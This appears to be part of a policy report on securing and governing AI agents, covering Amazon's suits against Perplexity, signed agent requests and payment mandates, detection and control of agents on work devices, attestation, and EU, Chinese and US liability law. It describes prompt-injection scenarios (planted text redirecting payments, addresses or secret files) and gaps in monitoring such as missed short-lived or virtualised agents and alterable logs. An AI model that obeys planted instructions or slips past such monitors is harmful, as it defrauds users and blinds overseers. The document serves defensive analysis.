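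Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then relied more heavily on its contracts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Muse of failing to identify itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon may have found Muse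 easier to recognise than Comet because Muse runs on virtual machines and not on the customer's device.

The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

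In the latest ruling, at the start of December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Perplexity broke the law. The claims could fit the exception that the appeals court left open if Perplexity's servers play a more direct part on those devices than on a computer.

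### Signed requests and limited permissions

A user-agent string is easy to fake, so engineers have proposed replacing it with a digital signature. In a design called Web Bot Auth, the company behind an agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks each signature against the public key, so someone without the secret key can't pretend to be that company's agent. OpenAI began signing the requests of its cloud-hosted ChatGPT agent in a similar way in 2025.

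Signing requests is harder for a device agent. If every copy of the program contained the same secret key, one user could extract it and sign anything. A provider could instead sign each request on its servers, or each phone could create its own key in protected hardware and get a certificate for it. Only the second method suits a fully local agent.

A signature shows which agent is making a request but not what the user has allowed it to do. A service can establish that through delegated authorisation, which gives the agent its own limited permission, such as a key that can only read a calendar, instead of the user's full login. The service can cancel this permission without closing the user's account.

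Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies the idea to shopping. It uses signed statements called mandates to record what the user asked for, what the shop offered and what the user agreed to pay. The following month, Visa published a related design that helps shops recognise approved agents by their signatures.

An order for the blood pressure tablets could combine these ideas as follows. The price and limits are invented, and the exact messages differ between proposals.

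1. The woman asks her agent to reorder her usual tablets for no more than £20. Her phone shows this instruction on a screen that the agent can't operate. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it, together with the name of the pharmacy, her home address and an expiry time of six o'clock.
2. The agent sends the instruction to the pharmacy in a request signed with its own key. The request includes the time and a number that the agent will never use again.
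3. The pharmacy checks both signatures. It also checks that the request is recent and that it hasn't seen the number before, so that nobody can copy the request and send it twice.
4. The pharmacy gives the agent permission to read one prescription and prepare one order. The agent can't change the address or see the rest of her medical record.
5. The pharmacy returns a signed basket with the medicine, the dose, the address and a price of £14.60.
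6. The phone displays the basket. The woman approves it, and the phone signs that exact version.
7. The card issuer receives proof of her approval for £14.60 to this pharmacy. It authorises the payment, and the pharmacy sends the tablets.

If planted text causes the agent to change the delivery address after step 6, the altered order no longer matches the signature and the pharmacy rejects it. If the agent tries to spend £200, the card issuer can see that she approved £14.60. The signed basket would also help settle a dispute over whether she ordered the wrong dose or the pharmacy sent it.

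The exchange is less safe if she lets the agent skip step 6. A deceived agent could then choose the wrong product, as long as it cost less than £20 and fitted her instruction. Far more wrong products would fit a vague instruction such as "buy something for my headache" than "reorder my usual tablets". Signatures also can't protect her if she approves a wrong basket without reading it, or if malware controls the screen she reads it on.

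If an agent taps through the pharmacy's ordinary app instead, the pharmacy would again have to look for unusual taps, unless it required the owner to approve every order, whether a person or an agent placed it.

Suppliers also have a commercial reason to avoid identifying their agents. A reliable signature would have made it easier for Amazon to block Perplexity's Comet, and Perplexity would have gained nothing unless Amazon had agreed to admit the agent. Suppliers are more likely to sign their agents' requests if services publish their conditions for admission and apply them equally to their own agents and competitors' agents. Without such a commitment, a pharmacy could use the signature to block safe agents that compare its prices with other pharmacies', as well as dangerous ones.

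## Enforcing rules on managed and disconnected devices

A pharmacy or bank encounters an agent only when the agent sends it a request, but an employer that manages the computer the agent runs on can look for it there and stop it before it contacts anyone. The employer does this by enrolling the computer in a management service such as Microsoft's Intune, which can install programs, change settings and run checks with more privileges than the employee has.

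Much of the evidence on how many agents run on work computers comes from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that 50.8% of developers in nearly 10,000 programming environments had installed at least one MCP server. The same vendor claims that security teams see about a third of the AI software their organisations use. These figures may be right for the machines the vendor examined, but they may not hold for other workplaces.

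### Finding an agent

Agents leave several kinds of traces on a computer, and each kind misses some agents.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Known products, editor extensions and add-on packages | Home-made scripts, which have no installer |
| Running processes | Programs running now and the commands they start | Agents that aren't running during the check, or that run inside a virtual machine |
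| Model files | Downloaded models in the usual folders | Agents that use a cloud model, and models stored elsewhere |
| Local ports | A model server such as Ollama waiting for requests at its usual address | Servers at another address, and models loaded directly by the agent |
| Processor load | A local model producing a lot of text | Idle local agents and nearly all cloud-model agents |

Processor load is probably the weakest of these signals, because games and video editing also keep a processor busy. Installed programs and model files can also mislead, since they may have gone unused for months.

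Home-made agents are the hardest to find. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python, and Windows then shows only that Python is running. A detector could instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as staying connected to an outside server and repeatedly running commands. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on pairs of otherwise identical scripts, one contacting an AI service and the other an ordinary service, such as a catalogue of software packages. Both rules flagged all three scripts that contacted ordinary services, as well as a routine software installation.

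Canale and Soulis's own open-source detector for Windows also checks which service a program contacts. It found all 12 test agents in most of five runs and flagged none of nine harmless workloads. This evidence is limited because they wrote the test agents themselves, used one computer, corrected the detector after earlier errors on some of the same tests, and scanned within seconds of each agent starting. With only 12 agents, the result is also statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

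Whether the detector catches an agent depends heavily on timing. It normally scans once an hour, so an agent that works for five minutes at a random time has only about a one in twelve chance of running during a scan. When an agent opened a connection every ten seconds and closed it five seconds later, the detector caught it in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments. The detector also missed an agent that had already finished, one that reached its model through an unknown relay server, and one inside WSL 2, a virtual machine that runs Linux on Windows.

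Microsoft's security software, Defender, finds local agents by looking for known products. Shteinberg (2026) says in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that it recognises more than 20 types of agent, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, and shows settings such as whether an agent approves its own actions. An agent that Defender doesn't recognise won't appear in the inventory. Microsoft notes that discovery alone doesn't raise alerts, so someone has to check the inventory or search the data.

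### What network monitoring and process logs leave out

Network monitoring misses a fully local agent's prompts because they go to the model server over a loopback connection, which stays inside the computer. Phones can also keep requests off the network. Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026) describes a Pixel 10 feature that can switch off Wi-Fi or open Google Maps by processing the command on the device.

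Underhill quotes Josh McCarthy of the security vendor Arms Cyber as saying that anti-malware software also tends to overlook legitimate model software. McCarthy has a product to sell, but in Canale and Soulis's tests, both rules that relied on outside connections missed the agent with a local model in every run, which supports the point about networks.

A process log can record that an agent opened a file of login keys at 14:03, but not which instruction led it to do so. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a support ticket but instead reads the user's server keys and contacts a website. The log entry for the key file might look the same if the user had asked the agent to connect to a server. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the user's request, the text the agent read and the model's replies.

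ADR, a system that Uber uses, gets this information from the session logs that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on the computer. A program collects the logs every hour and reconstructs each session from the prompt to the action. It runs on more than 7,200 machines. In the developers' own benchmark, ADR detected 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. ADR depends on the agent keeping an accurate log in a known format, and an agent with the user's privileges might be able to alter that log.

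*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Linux program that monitors agents without relying on their logs. It reads the messages between agent and model just before encryption or just after decryption, and matches them with the files and commands that follow. In one test, a web page contained instructions for a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight linked the page to the theft, and a second model judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The test covered only one staged attack and didn't measure false alarms. The method would also need changes for a local model server that receives unencrypted requests.

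Both systems read what employees ask their agents. Canale and Soulis's detector deliberately does not read these requests, which protects privacy but leaves the reason for an action unknown.

### From approved software to removal

The organisation can start by deciding which programs may run. Microsoft lets administrators block "common ways" of running OpenClaw on Windows computers enrolled in Intune. Related settings restrict WSL and Node.js, a general-purpose program that many agents need. According to *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*, Microsoft warns that these settings may miss some ways of running an agent and disrupt legitimate software.

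A list of permitted programs is stricter than a list of blocked ones because it also blocks new or renamed agents. But a company that permits Python for its developers may also have permitted every agent written in Python, unless it controls individual scripts too. It can also limit which models run by having the model server check each file's checksum against an approved list, but this fails if the employee can install a different model server.

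A company can also limit what an agent can reach by controlling its credentials. Shteinberg describes a ChatGPT desktop app on a computer linked to an Amazon cloud account. The agent had no cloud permissions of its own, but it could reach stored files and an encryption key through the employee's account. A company can give the agent a separate account and short-lived keys for only the services it needs, similar to the precautions for OpenClaw.

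Software on the device can also check an action before the agent carries it out. Microsoft describes a preview feature in Defender that uses hooks, which are points where an agent pauses so that another program can inspect its work. Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. If a web page tells a programming agent to post a file of secrets online, Defender can block the agent before the data leaves. At launch the feature worked only with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, a range that Miller (2026) calls "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*.

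This check has to recognise prompt injection, which scanners in the phone tests often failed to do when the text looked ordinary. Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate. Microsoft advises customers to start in a mode that only records detections and to check for false alarms for one to two weeks before blocking anything.

A fixed rule can limit harm even when an attack goes undetected. In September 2026, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommended putting a "mediator" between the model and its tools. The mediator is an ordinary program that permits only listed actions, limits their details and frequency, and releases a credential only for an approved action. For example, it might let an agent email only colleagues, at most 20 times an hour. A deceived agent could still send a colleague false figures, so Microsoft also recommends independent approval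 or another safeguard for irreversible or high-consequence actions.

Logs help the organisation find out what got past these checks. A disconnected computer has to store them until it can upload them, and anyone with administrator rights may be able to delete them first. Canale and Soulis suggest treating more than a day without a scan report as a warning. That works for office computers, but a missing report is little evidence of a problem on a laptop that is supposed to be offline.

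Any packages an agent installed, scripts it scheduled or MCP servers it started can keep running after the organisation uninstalls it. The organisation also has to revoke any keys the agent could have copied.

### A laptop offline for a week

Suppose an engineer takes a company laptop to a site with no internet from Monday at nine until the following Monday at nine. The laptop has an approved, fully local agent that sorts inspection reports. On Tuesday at nine, the company learns that the agent's model follows instructions in a certain kind of planted text, so it withdraws its approval of the model and cancels the agent's key to the customer database.

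| Control | During the week offline | After the laptop reconnects |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved programs and models | Monday's list still applies, so the withdrawn model keeps running | The model stops once the new list takes effect |
| Database key | The agent can't reach the database, but can read any copy on the laptop | The database rejects the key immediately |
| Mediator on the laptop | Keeps enforcing Monday's rules | Receives the new rules |
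| Logs | Build up on the disk | The company sees them for the first time |
| Order to remove the agent | Waits on the company's server | Takes effect once the laptop receives it |

Microsoft says its policy for blocking OpenClaw takes between 15 minutes and eight hours to apply, depending on the organisation's settings. If the new list took as long to apply, the withdrawn model could run for up to six days and eight hours after the company's decision.

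An offline agent can't send a report to a stranger, but it can still delete or alter reports, and planted text can still reach it in a document on a USB stick. An email it writes offline could wait in the outbox and go out within seconds of the laptop reconnecting, hours before the new list takes effect. The company can prevent this by having its mail server refuse connections from the laptop until the laptop has received the current rules.

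Another option is to make access expire. Microsoft's September guidance treats the release of a key as a renewable lease. If the key that decrypts the reports lasts 24 hours, the agent loses access on Tuesday morning even though no notice of the problem has reached the laptop. The engineer may also lose access for most of the trip. A seven-day lease would let her work, but the faulty model would keep its access for the whole week. The laptop also needs a way to measure time that isn't affected when someone sets back its clock.

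### Attestation

A compromised laptop could falsely report that it has the current rules and no unapproved software. Attestation makes this harder by having a security chip vouch for the software. It works in four steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** Each piece of software calculates a checksum of the next piece before starting it. The chip combines this checksum with a value it already holds: $$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \mathbin{\|} m)$$ Here $m$ is the new checksum, $r_{\text{old}}$ is the chip's current value, $\|$ means joining the two, and $H$ is the function that turns the result into the chip's new value. Software can add to the value but can't simply set it to a chosen one, so altering any measured piece changes the final value.
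2. **Signed report.** A verifier, such as the company's server, sends the laptop a random number. The chip signs this number and its final value with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. **Verifier's check.** The verifier confirms that a genuine chip signed the report and that the value matches approved software. It also checks the random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report.
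4. **Release of a key.** If everything matches, the verifier sends a key that lets the laptop decrypt the reports or use a service. The laptop needs a new report to renew it.

Attestation proves which measured software is running, but not that the agent will behave as intended. An instruction planted in an inspection report doesn't change that software, so a hijacked agent can still pass attestation.

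The software measured at start-up may not include the model. Microsoft therefore also asks for provenance, which is evidence of where a model, tool description or other component came from and how its supplier built it. The verifier should require both kinds of evidence, because an approved system could load a poisoned model and a genuine model could run on a compromised system. Even with both, a document with a valid signature can contain a malicious instruction.

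The engineer's laptop can't contact the company's verifier during the week. Its chip could hold the decryption key and release it only if the start-up value is correct. This would deny the key to altered software, but the chip would still release it to the software approved on Monday because it couldn't receive Tuesday's decision. Microsoft recommends deferring risky operations when the hardware can't protect the data or provide acceptable evidence.

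Microsoft wrote its guidance partly for model developers. A customer that runs a developer's model on its own hardware may be able to copy the model, so the developer might demand attestation before sending the decryption key. The customer wants to limit what the model can do with the customer's data. Attestation can help both parties, but the guidance is design advice from a company that sells security products, and it reports no tests.

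### AISeal and the limits of inspection

Google's AISeal isolates personal data on Android phones in a protected virtual machine with its own memory. pKVM, a layer of software beneath Android, prevents Android from reading that memory. Google designed AISeal to keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole of Android. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced it on 7 October.

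The protected machine can hold a database of information from the user's emails, messages and calendar. Google also wants models and agents to run there. An assistant could then summarise the user's day inside the protected machine and pass only the summary to Android. Sada El-Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق* reports that Google has begun rolling out the protected storage but has given no date for models or agents and hasn't named any phones that have it. A phone with a compatible chip, such as MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro, may not yet run its assistant inside AISeal.

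The finished version would still be open to prompt injection, because the protected database could include emails from strangers. AISeal's outbound controls might stop an agent from sending out the whole database, but they have to let answers through, and an answer can contain a secret. An attacker who controls Android could also read the summary when the phone displays it.

Isolation that keeps out attackers also limits inspection. Canale and Soulis's detector couldn't see the agent in WSL 2, even though WSL 2 isn't meant to hide anything from the computer's owner. AISeal's barrier is deliberately stronger. If an agent ran inside it, neither an employer's monitoring program in Android nor an investigator after an attack could read the agent's prompts unless AISeal passed them on.

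Outsiders can instead check the software that handles the data. Google allows this for Private AI Compute, a sealed part of its cloud. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of the server software and the results of an independent audit. A user's device can check that the software is genuine before sending any data. These checks give some assurance about how the system handles everyone's data, but they don't show why an agent opened a particular message.

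An isolated agent could also export a signed list of its actions without the data behind them. An employer would learn, for example, that the agent had sent forty emails in an hour, but not their contents. The employer would then know enough to stop the agent, though perhaps not enough to find the instruction that had misled it.

### Devices the organisation doesn't manage

These tools don't work on privately owned devices without the owner's consent. Intune's block works only on enrolled computers, and Defender's checks work only on devices that the organisation has connected to the service. Canale and Soulis exclude unmanaged personal devices from their study. An employer can require employees to enrol a phone before they read work email on it, but an employee can refuse and keep work email off the phone.

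If the woman who ordered blood pressure tablets hasn't enrolled her computer in device management, her employer can't search it for agents, block a model or collect its logs. An online service could require an attestation report and refuse her access without one, but it couldn't inspect her files or remove her agent. Canale and Soulis warn that blocking agents on work computers may push employees towards personal devices, though they didn't measure how often this happens. An employer that blocks an agent on a work laptop would have no direct way to see the same employee using it at home.

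## What the law requires and of whom

An employer can't control an agent on a computer it doesn't manage, but the law may still impose duties on the people and companies behind that agent. Suppose a man asks an agent on his phone to pay a €480 invoice from his plumber. The agent searches his email for the invoice and also reads a message in which a fraudster has planted an instruction to use a new account number. The agent enters that number in the banking app and sends the money. The fraudster has committed a crime but may be impossible to find, so the man will want to know whether anyone else has to repay him.

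The model developer, the maker of the controlling program, the phone maker, the app suppliers, the bank and the user could all have some responsibility. In the EU, the bank's duty to refund certain payments is the most definite. The technology companies' duties mostly concern how they design, document and repair their products.

### What the bank owes its customer

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the customer's banking app doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. The bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, and it might argue that letting an agent operate the app was negligent in itself. The Directive dates from 2015 and doesn't settle the point.

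Whether the man gets a refund depends largely on how the payment was approved. For most online transfers, the bank has to ask for two kinds of proof, such as possession of the phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to one amount and one recipient. If the agent got past this check by reading a code in a text message, the man has a good case for a refund. If he touched the fingerprint sensor without noticing the new account number, he probably authorised the payment, even though the fraudster had deceived his agent. A confirmation screen is one of the better safeguards against prompt injection, but it can also shift the loss from the bank to the user.

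Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. A warning would probably have exposed this fraud if the man had seen it. An agent that operates the banking app might dismiss the warning before the customer sees it.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that would extend refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The rules wouldn't help the man, because the fraudster posed as his plumber.

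### An agent that came with the phone

Gemini leaves payments to the user, and its screen automation wasn't available in the EU in late 2026. The first-party case is therefore a hypothetical built-in agent, similar to Gemini, that uses a cloud model and is allowed to complete payments.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have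 until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training for the model behind a leading phone agent may well have exceeded this figure. But the rules on systemic risk deal with large-scale harm, and a developer could document and test its model thoroughly without preventing the theft of €480.

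The company that combines the model with a controlling program and offers the result under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and paying household bills isn't one of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which makes little difference to the man's case.

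The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant because it deals with weaknesses that attackers exploit. It covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially, and any cloud service the product needs to work if the same company makes both. Manufacturers must design their products securely, repair vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If different companies make the phone and the program that controls it, both would count as manufacturers.

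Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Its design and update duties begin on 11 December 2027.

If the phone maker learned how the fraudster had deceived the agent, it might have to report the attack, depending on whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Fixing the weakness completely would be harder than reporting the attack. The defences that Chen and colleagues tested stopped only some attacks and often interfered with the user's task, so regulators will have to decide how much protection is enough.

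Even if a manufacturer broke these rules, the man wouldn't automatically get his money back. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss. If the planted instruction had made the agent delete his photographs, he might have had a claim under the Directive. He would have to rely on payment law, a contract or national rules on negligence to recover the €480.

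### A fully local agent with no company behind it

Suppose the man instead runs OpenClaw on his own computer with a downloaded model and lets it use his email and his bank's website. The bank's duties stay the same, but most of the other duties shrink or disappear.

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its duties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says that to qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

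A model small enough for a home computer will rarely reach the systemic-risk threshold. Developers estimate the number of calculations in training as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of calculations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The developers of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, reported using about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with nine billion parameters on that much text would take about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model, but only a fifth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

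Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Only removing a model's refusals will almost certainly take far less.

The makers of the controlling program may have few duties too. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to open-source systems unless their use is high-risk or falls under certain special rules. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A foundation that supports such software for business use has lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and doesn't face fines under the Act. A company that sold a product based on OpenClaw would have the full duties of a manufacturer.

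In the AI Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes personal, non-professional use, so a man who uses an agent to pay for repairs to his home isn't a deployer, though he would be if he used it to pay for repairs to his shop. Even then, he would have few duties under the Act, because deployers' duties mainly concern high-risk systems.

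| Party | First-party agent in the EU | Fully local open-source agent in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act duties, including safety duties for models with systemic risk | Reduced duties if the model meets the open-source conditions |
| Maker of the controlling program | Security, updates and reporting | Few or none if nobody supplies the program commercially |
| Maker of the phone or computer | Security of the device and the software supplied with it | The same, but not for an agent the owner installs |
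| Supplier of the email or banking app | Security of its own app | The same |
| Bank | Refund of unauthorised payments, check of the recipient's name | The same |
| User | Bears the loss if he authorised the payment or was grossly negligent | The same, and has to maintain the agent himself |

### Opening Gemini's access to rivals

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give rivals the same access to Android's features as its own services have. From 2027, an outside company's agent might therefore have the access to Android that Google now reserves for Gemini. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that such a rule is necessary because most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system also controls how other companies reach them.

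The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and issued a binding decision on 16 July. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, including AppFunctions and Computer Control, the framework behind Gemini's screen automation. Google must open the features free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, and can't require an assistant to be the user's default. Most of the changes are due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

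Google may require a certificate for five of the features: screen automation, actions in apps, control of system settings, central access to apps' stored data, and suggestions based on the user's context. It must publish final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and assess each one within four weeks. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants.

Google objects that these safeguards are too weak. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) warn that attackers could use planted text to hijack an agent with deep access to the phone. They also object that continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen doesn't require a certificate, and that users will be able to bypass certification even for screen automation. A fraudster could then persuade someone to give a malicious app control of the phone.

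The Commission's description supports Google's concern on that point. The Commission says users will always be able to consent to any of the features for the assistants they install, and consent is a weak safeguard if a fraudster is guiding the user through the screens. But Kleidermacher and Liderman overstate the danger when they call the access to microphones and screens hidden, since the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness for rival assistants as for Google's own services.

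They also claim that outside certifiers could admit apps without any oversight by Google. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) says that, under the decision, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Twelve outside experts signed Google's article, but several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter requirements.

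Wolters Kluwer raises the opposite concern, that Google has too much control over its rivals. In an earlier decision, the Commission told Apple that a platform couldn't choose which companies benefit from this part of the DMA. But it now lets Google set conditions for the features that matter most to a rival assistant. One condition requires the assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" but doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

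Published attack rates can't easily serve as a standard for certifying assistants, because they depend heavily on how the attacker prepares the text. A provider can also replace an assistant's cloud model after certification, so Google would need to test assistants repeatedly with new attacks. For rivals to trust the results, it would also need to apply the same tests to Gemini.

Apple (2026) proposed another arrangement in its response to the Commission's draft in May, in which a rival assistant would send its request to a trusted agent in the operating system. That agent would carry out permitted actions without giving the rival direct access to the user's apps. This could stop the payment to the fraudster if the system's agent applied a fixed rule to new recipients. But a deceived assistant could still pass on the wrong account number, and rivals would depend on a platform owner that competes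 with them. Apple has an interest in the outcome. It acknowledges that the measures don't apply to its products but objects to any later attempt to extend them to iPhones.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposes giving all assistants ordinary app-level access but requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deeper access. The timing makes this difficult because the Android changes are due by August 2027, more than four months before the Act's main security duties begin. The Act also lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves, so complying with it wouldn't always involve an independent test.

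The decision could still improve security for people who already use third-party agents. Computer Control's limits make it safer than open developer access or an unrestricted accessibility service. The gain will depend on whether users switch to certified assistants or use the bypass to install unsafe ones.

Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It also asked for temporary relief, but Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) cites reports that this request covered only a separate decision on sharing search data. If so, Google must keep preparing the Android changes during the appeal. The proceedings that led to the July decision can't result in a fine, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability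 on Android* (2026) explains, but companies that break the DMA can be fined up to 10% of their annual global revenue.

### China

The Doubao phone gave its agent system-level permission to send taps to any app. In March 2026, Sacks found that China had no rule to stop other manufacturers from doing the same, and reported that industry experts expected new rules once the authorities understood the technology better.

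China's law on personal information already binds the companies that supply such agents. It requires them to get separate consent before handling sensitive information, including bank account details. Like the AI Act's definition of a deployer, it excludes individuals acting for personal or family purposes, so it wouldn't normally apply to someone who runs a fully local agent to pay their own bills.

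Sacks describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute. The agents used accessibility permissions to read the screen and operate apps without notifying the user, and could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off after a task, but others left it on after ordering a ride. People the researchers interviewed said that users should be notified before an agent uses the permission and have a switch to control it.

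| Chinese measure | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information law | In force since 2021 | Yes, for companies and public bodies that handle personal data |
| Industry guidelines requiring consent from both the user and the app | December 2025 | No |
| Industry ministry's warning about badly configured OpenClaw installations | February 2026 | No |
| Recommendations on agents in finance from an industry alliance | By March 2026 | No |
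| Instruction not to install OpenClaw on office devices | March 2026 | Only for the state enterprises and agencies that received it |

Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has proposed that agents stop before high-risk actions, such as transferring money, and return control to the user. He suggests this could become mandatory. Such a rule would give the man a chance to notice the fraudster's account number, though he would have to check it himself. Another proposal would require phones to locally process the most sensitive data, such as chats and photo albums. That would protect users' privacy but wouldn't prevent the fraud, because a local model can also follow planted instructions.

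### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many American companies follow. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents against threats such as prompt injection. In February, NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre asked in the paper how an organisation should identify its agents, limit what they may do and link their actions to a responsible person.

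This work could eventually help a bank recognise the man's agent and check whether it had permission to pay a new recipient. But the concept paper is mainly about agents inside organisations, where an administrator can issue and cancel credentials. Private companies also don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a law or contract requires it.

Binding rules on payments already exist. If the man lived in the United States and lost $480, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, could protect him. They limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, which are those that someone else starts without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the loss or theft within two business days of discovering it, and can rise to $500 after that.

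The definition doesn't fit an agent neatly. The man could argue that the fraudster started the transfer by manipulating his software. The bank could reply that the man started it himself, using the agent as a tool. The bank might also invoke an exception for transfers by a person the consumer has given access to the account, but the exception may not apply because the agent isn't a person.

The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the AI assistant as the customer's tool, which protected Perplexity as its supplier. A bank could use the same reasoning to leave the customer with the loss from a transfer an assistant made. The comparison is imperfect because the case was about who had accessed a computer, while under Regulation E the question is whether the person who started the transfer had authority to do so.

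The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. If a supplier advertised that its agent couldn't make a payment without approval, and the agent could, the claim might be deceptive. This gives the regulator more grounds to act against a company that sells an agent than against volunteers who publish code with a warning about its risks.

### Agency law when no company runs the agent

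Kolt looks for guidance in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In the definition he uses, two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty. Kolt combines this law with the economic theory of what can go wrong when one person delegates work to another.

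Kolt identifies four problems, all of which arise in the payment to the plumber. The agent has read messages that the man hasn't seen. He authorized it to pay an invoice but didn't say whether it could accept a new account number. It was supposed to serve him but followed someone else's instruction. And it may have delegated part of the work to another agent or tool without his knowledge.

Agency law is most useful for deciding what an agent had authority to do. A human assistant given the same request would have permission to pay the plumber, and probably to do the small tasks this requires, such as opening the banking app, but not to pay a stranger. A principal can still be bound by an unauthorised act if the principal's own conduct gave an outsider good reason to believe that the agent had authority. A bank might argue that the man did this by leaving the agent in a signed-in account,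 though payment law may protect him either way.

The comparison has limits even when a company runs the agent. A software agent can't agree to serve anyone, and it has no wages to lose and no property to pay damages with. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument, not as a legal agent. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems and suggest principles for regulation, and proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

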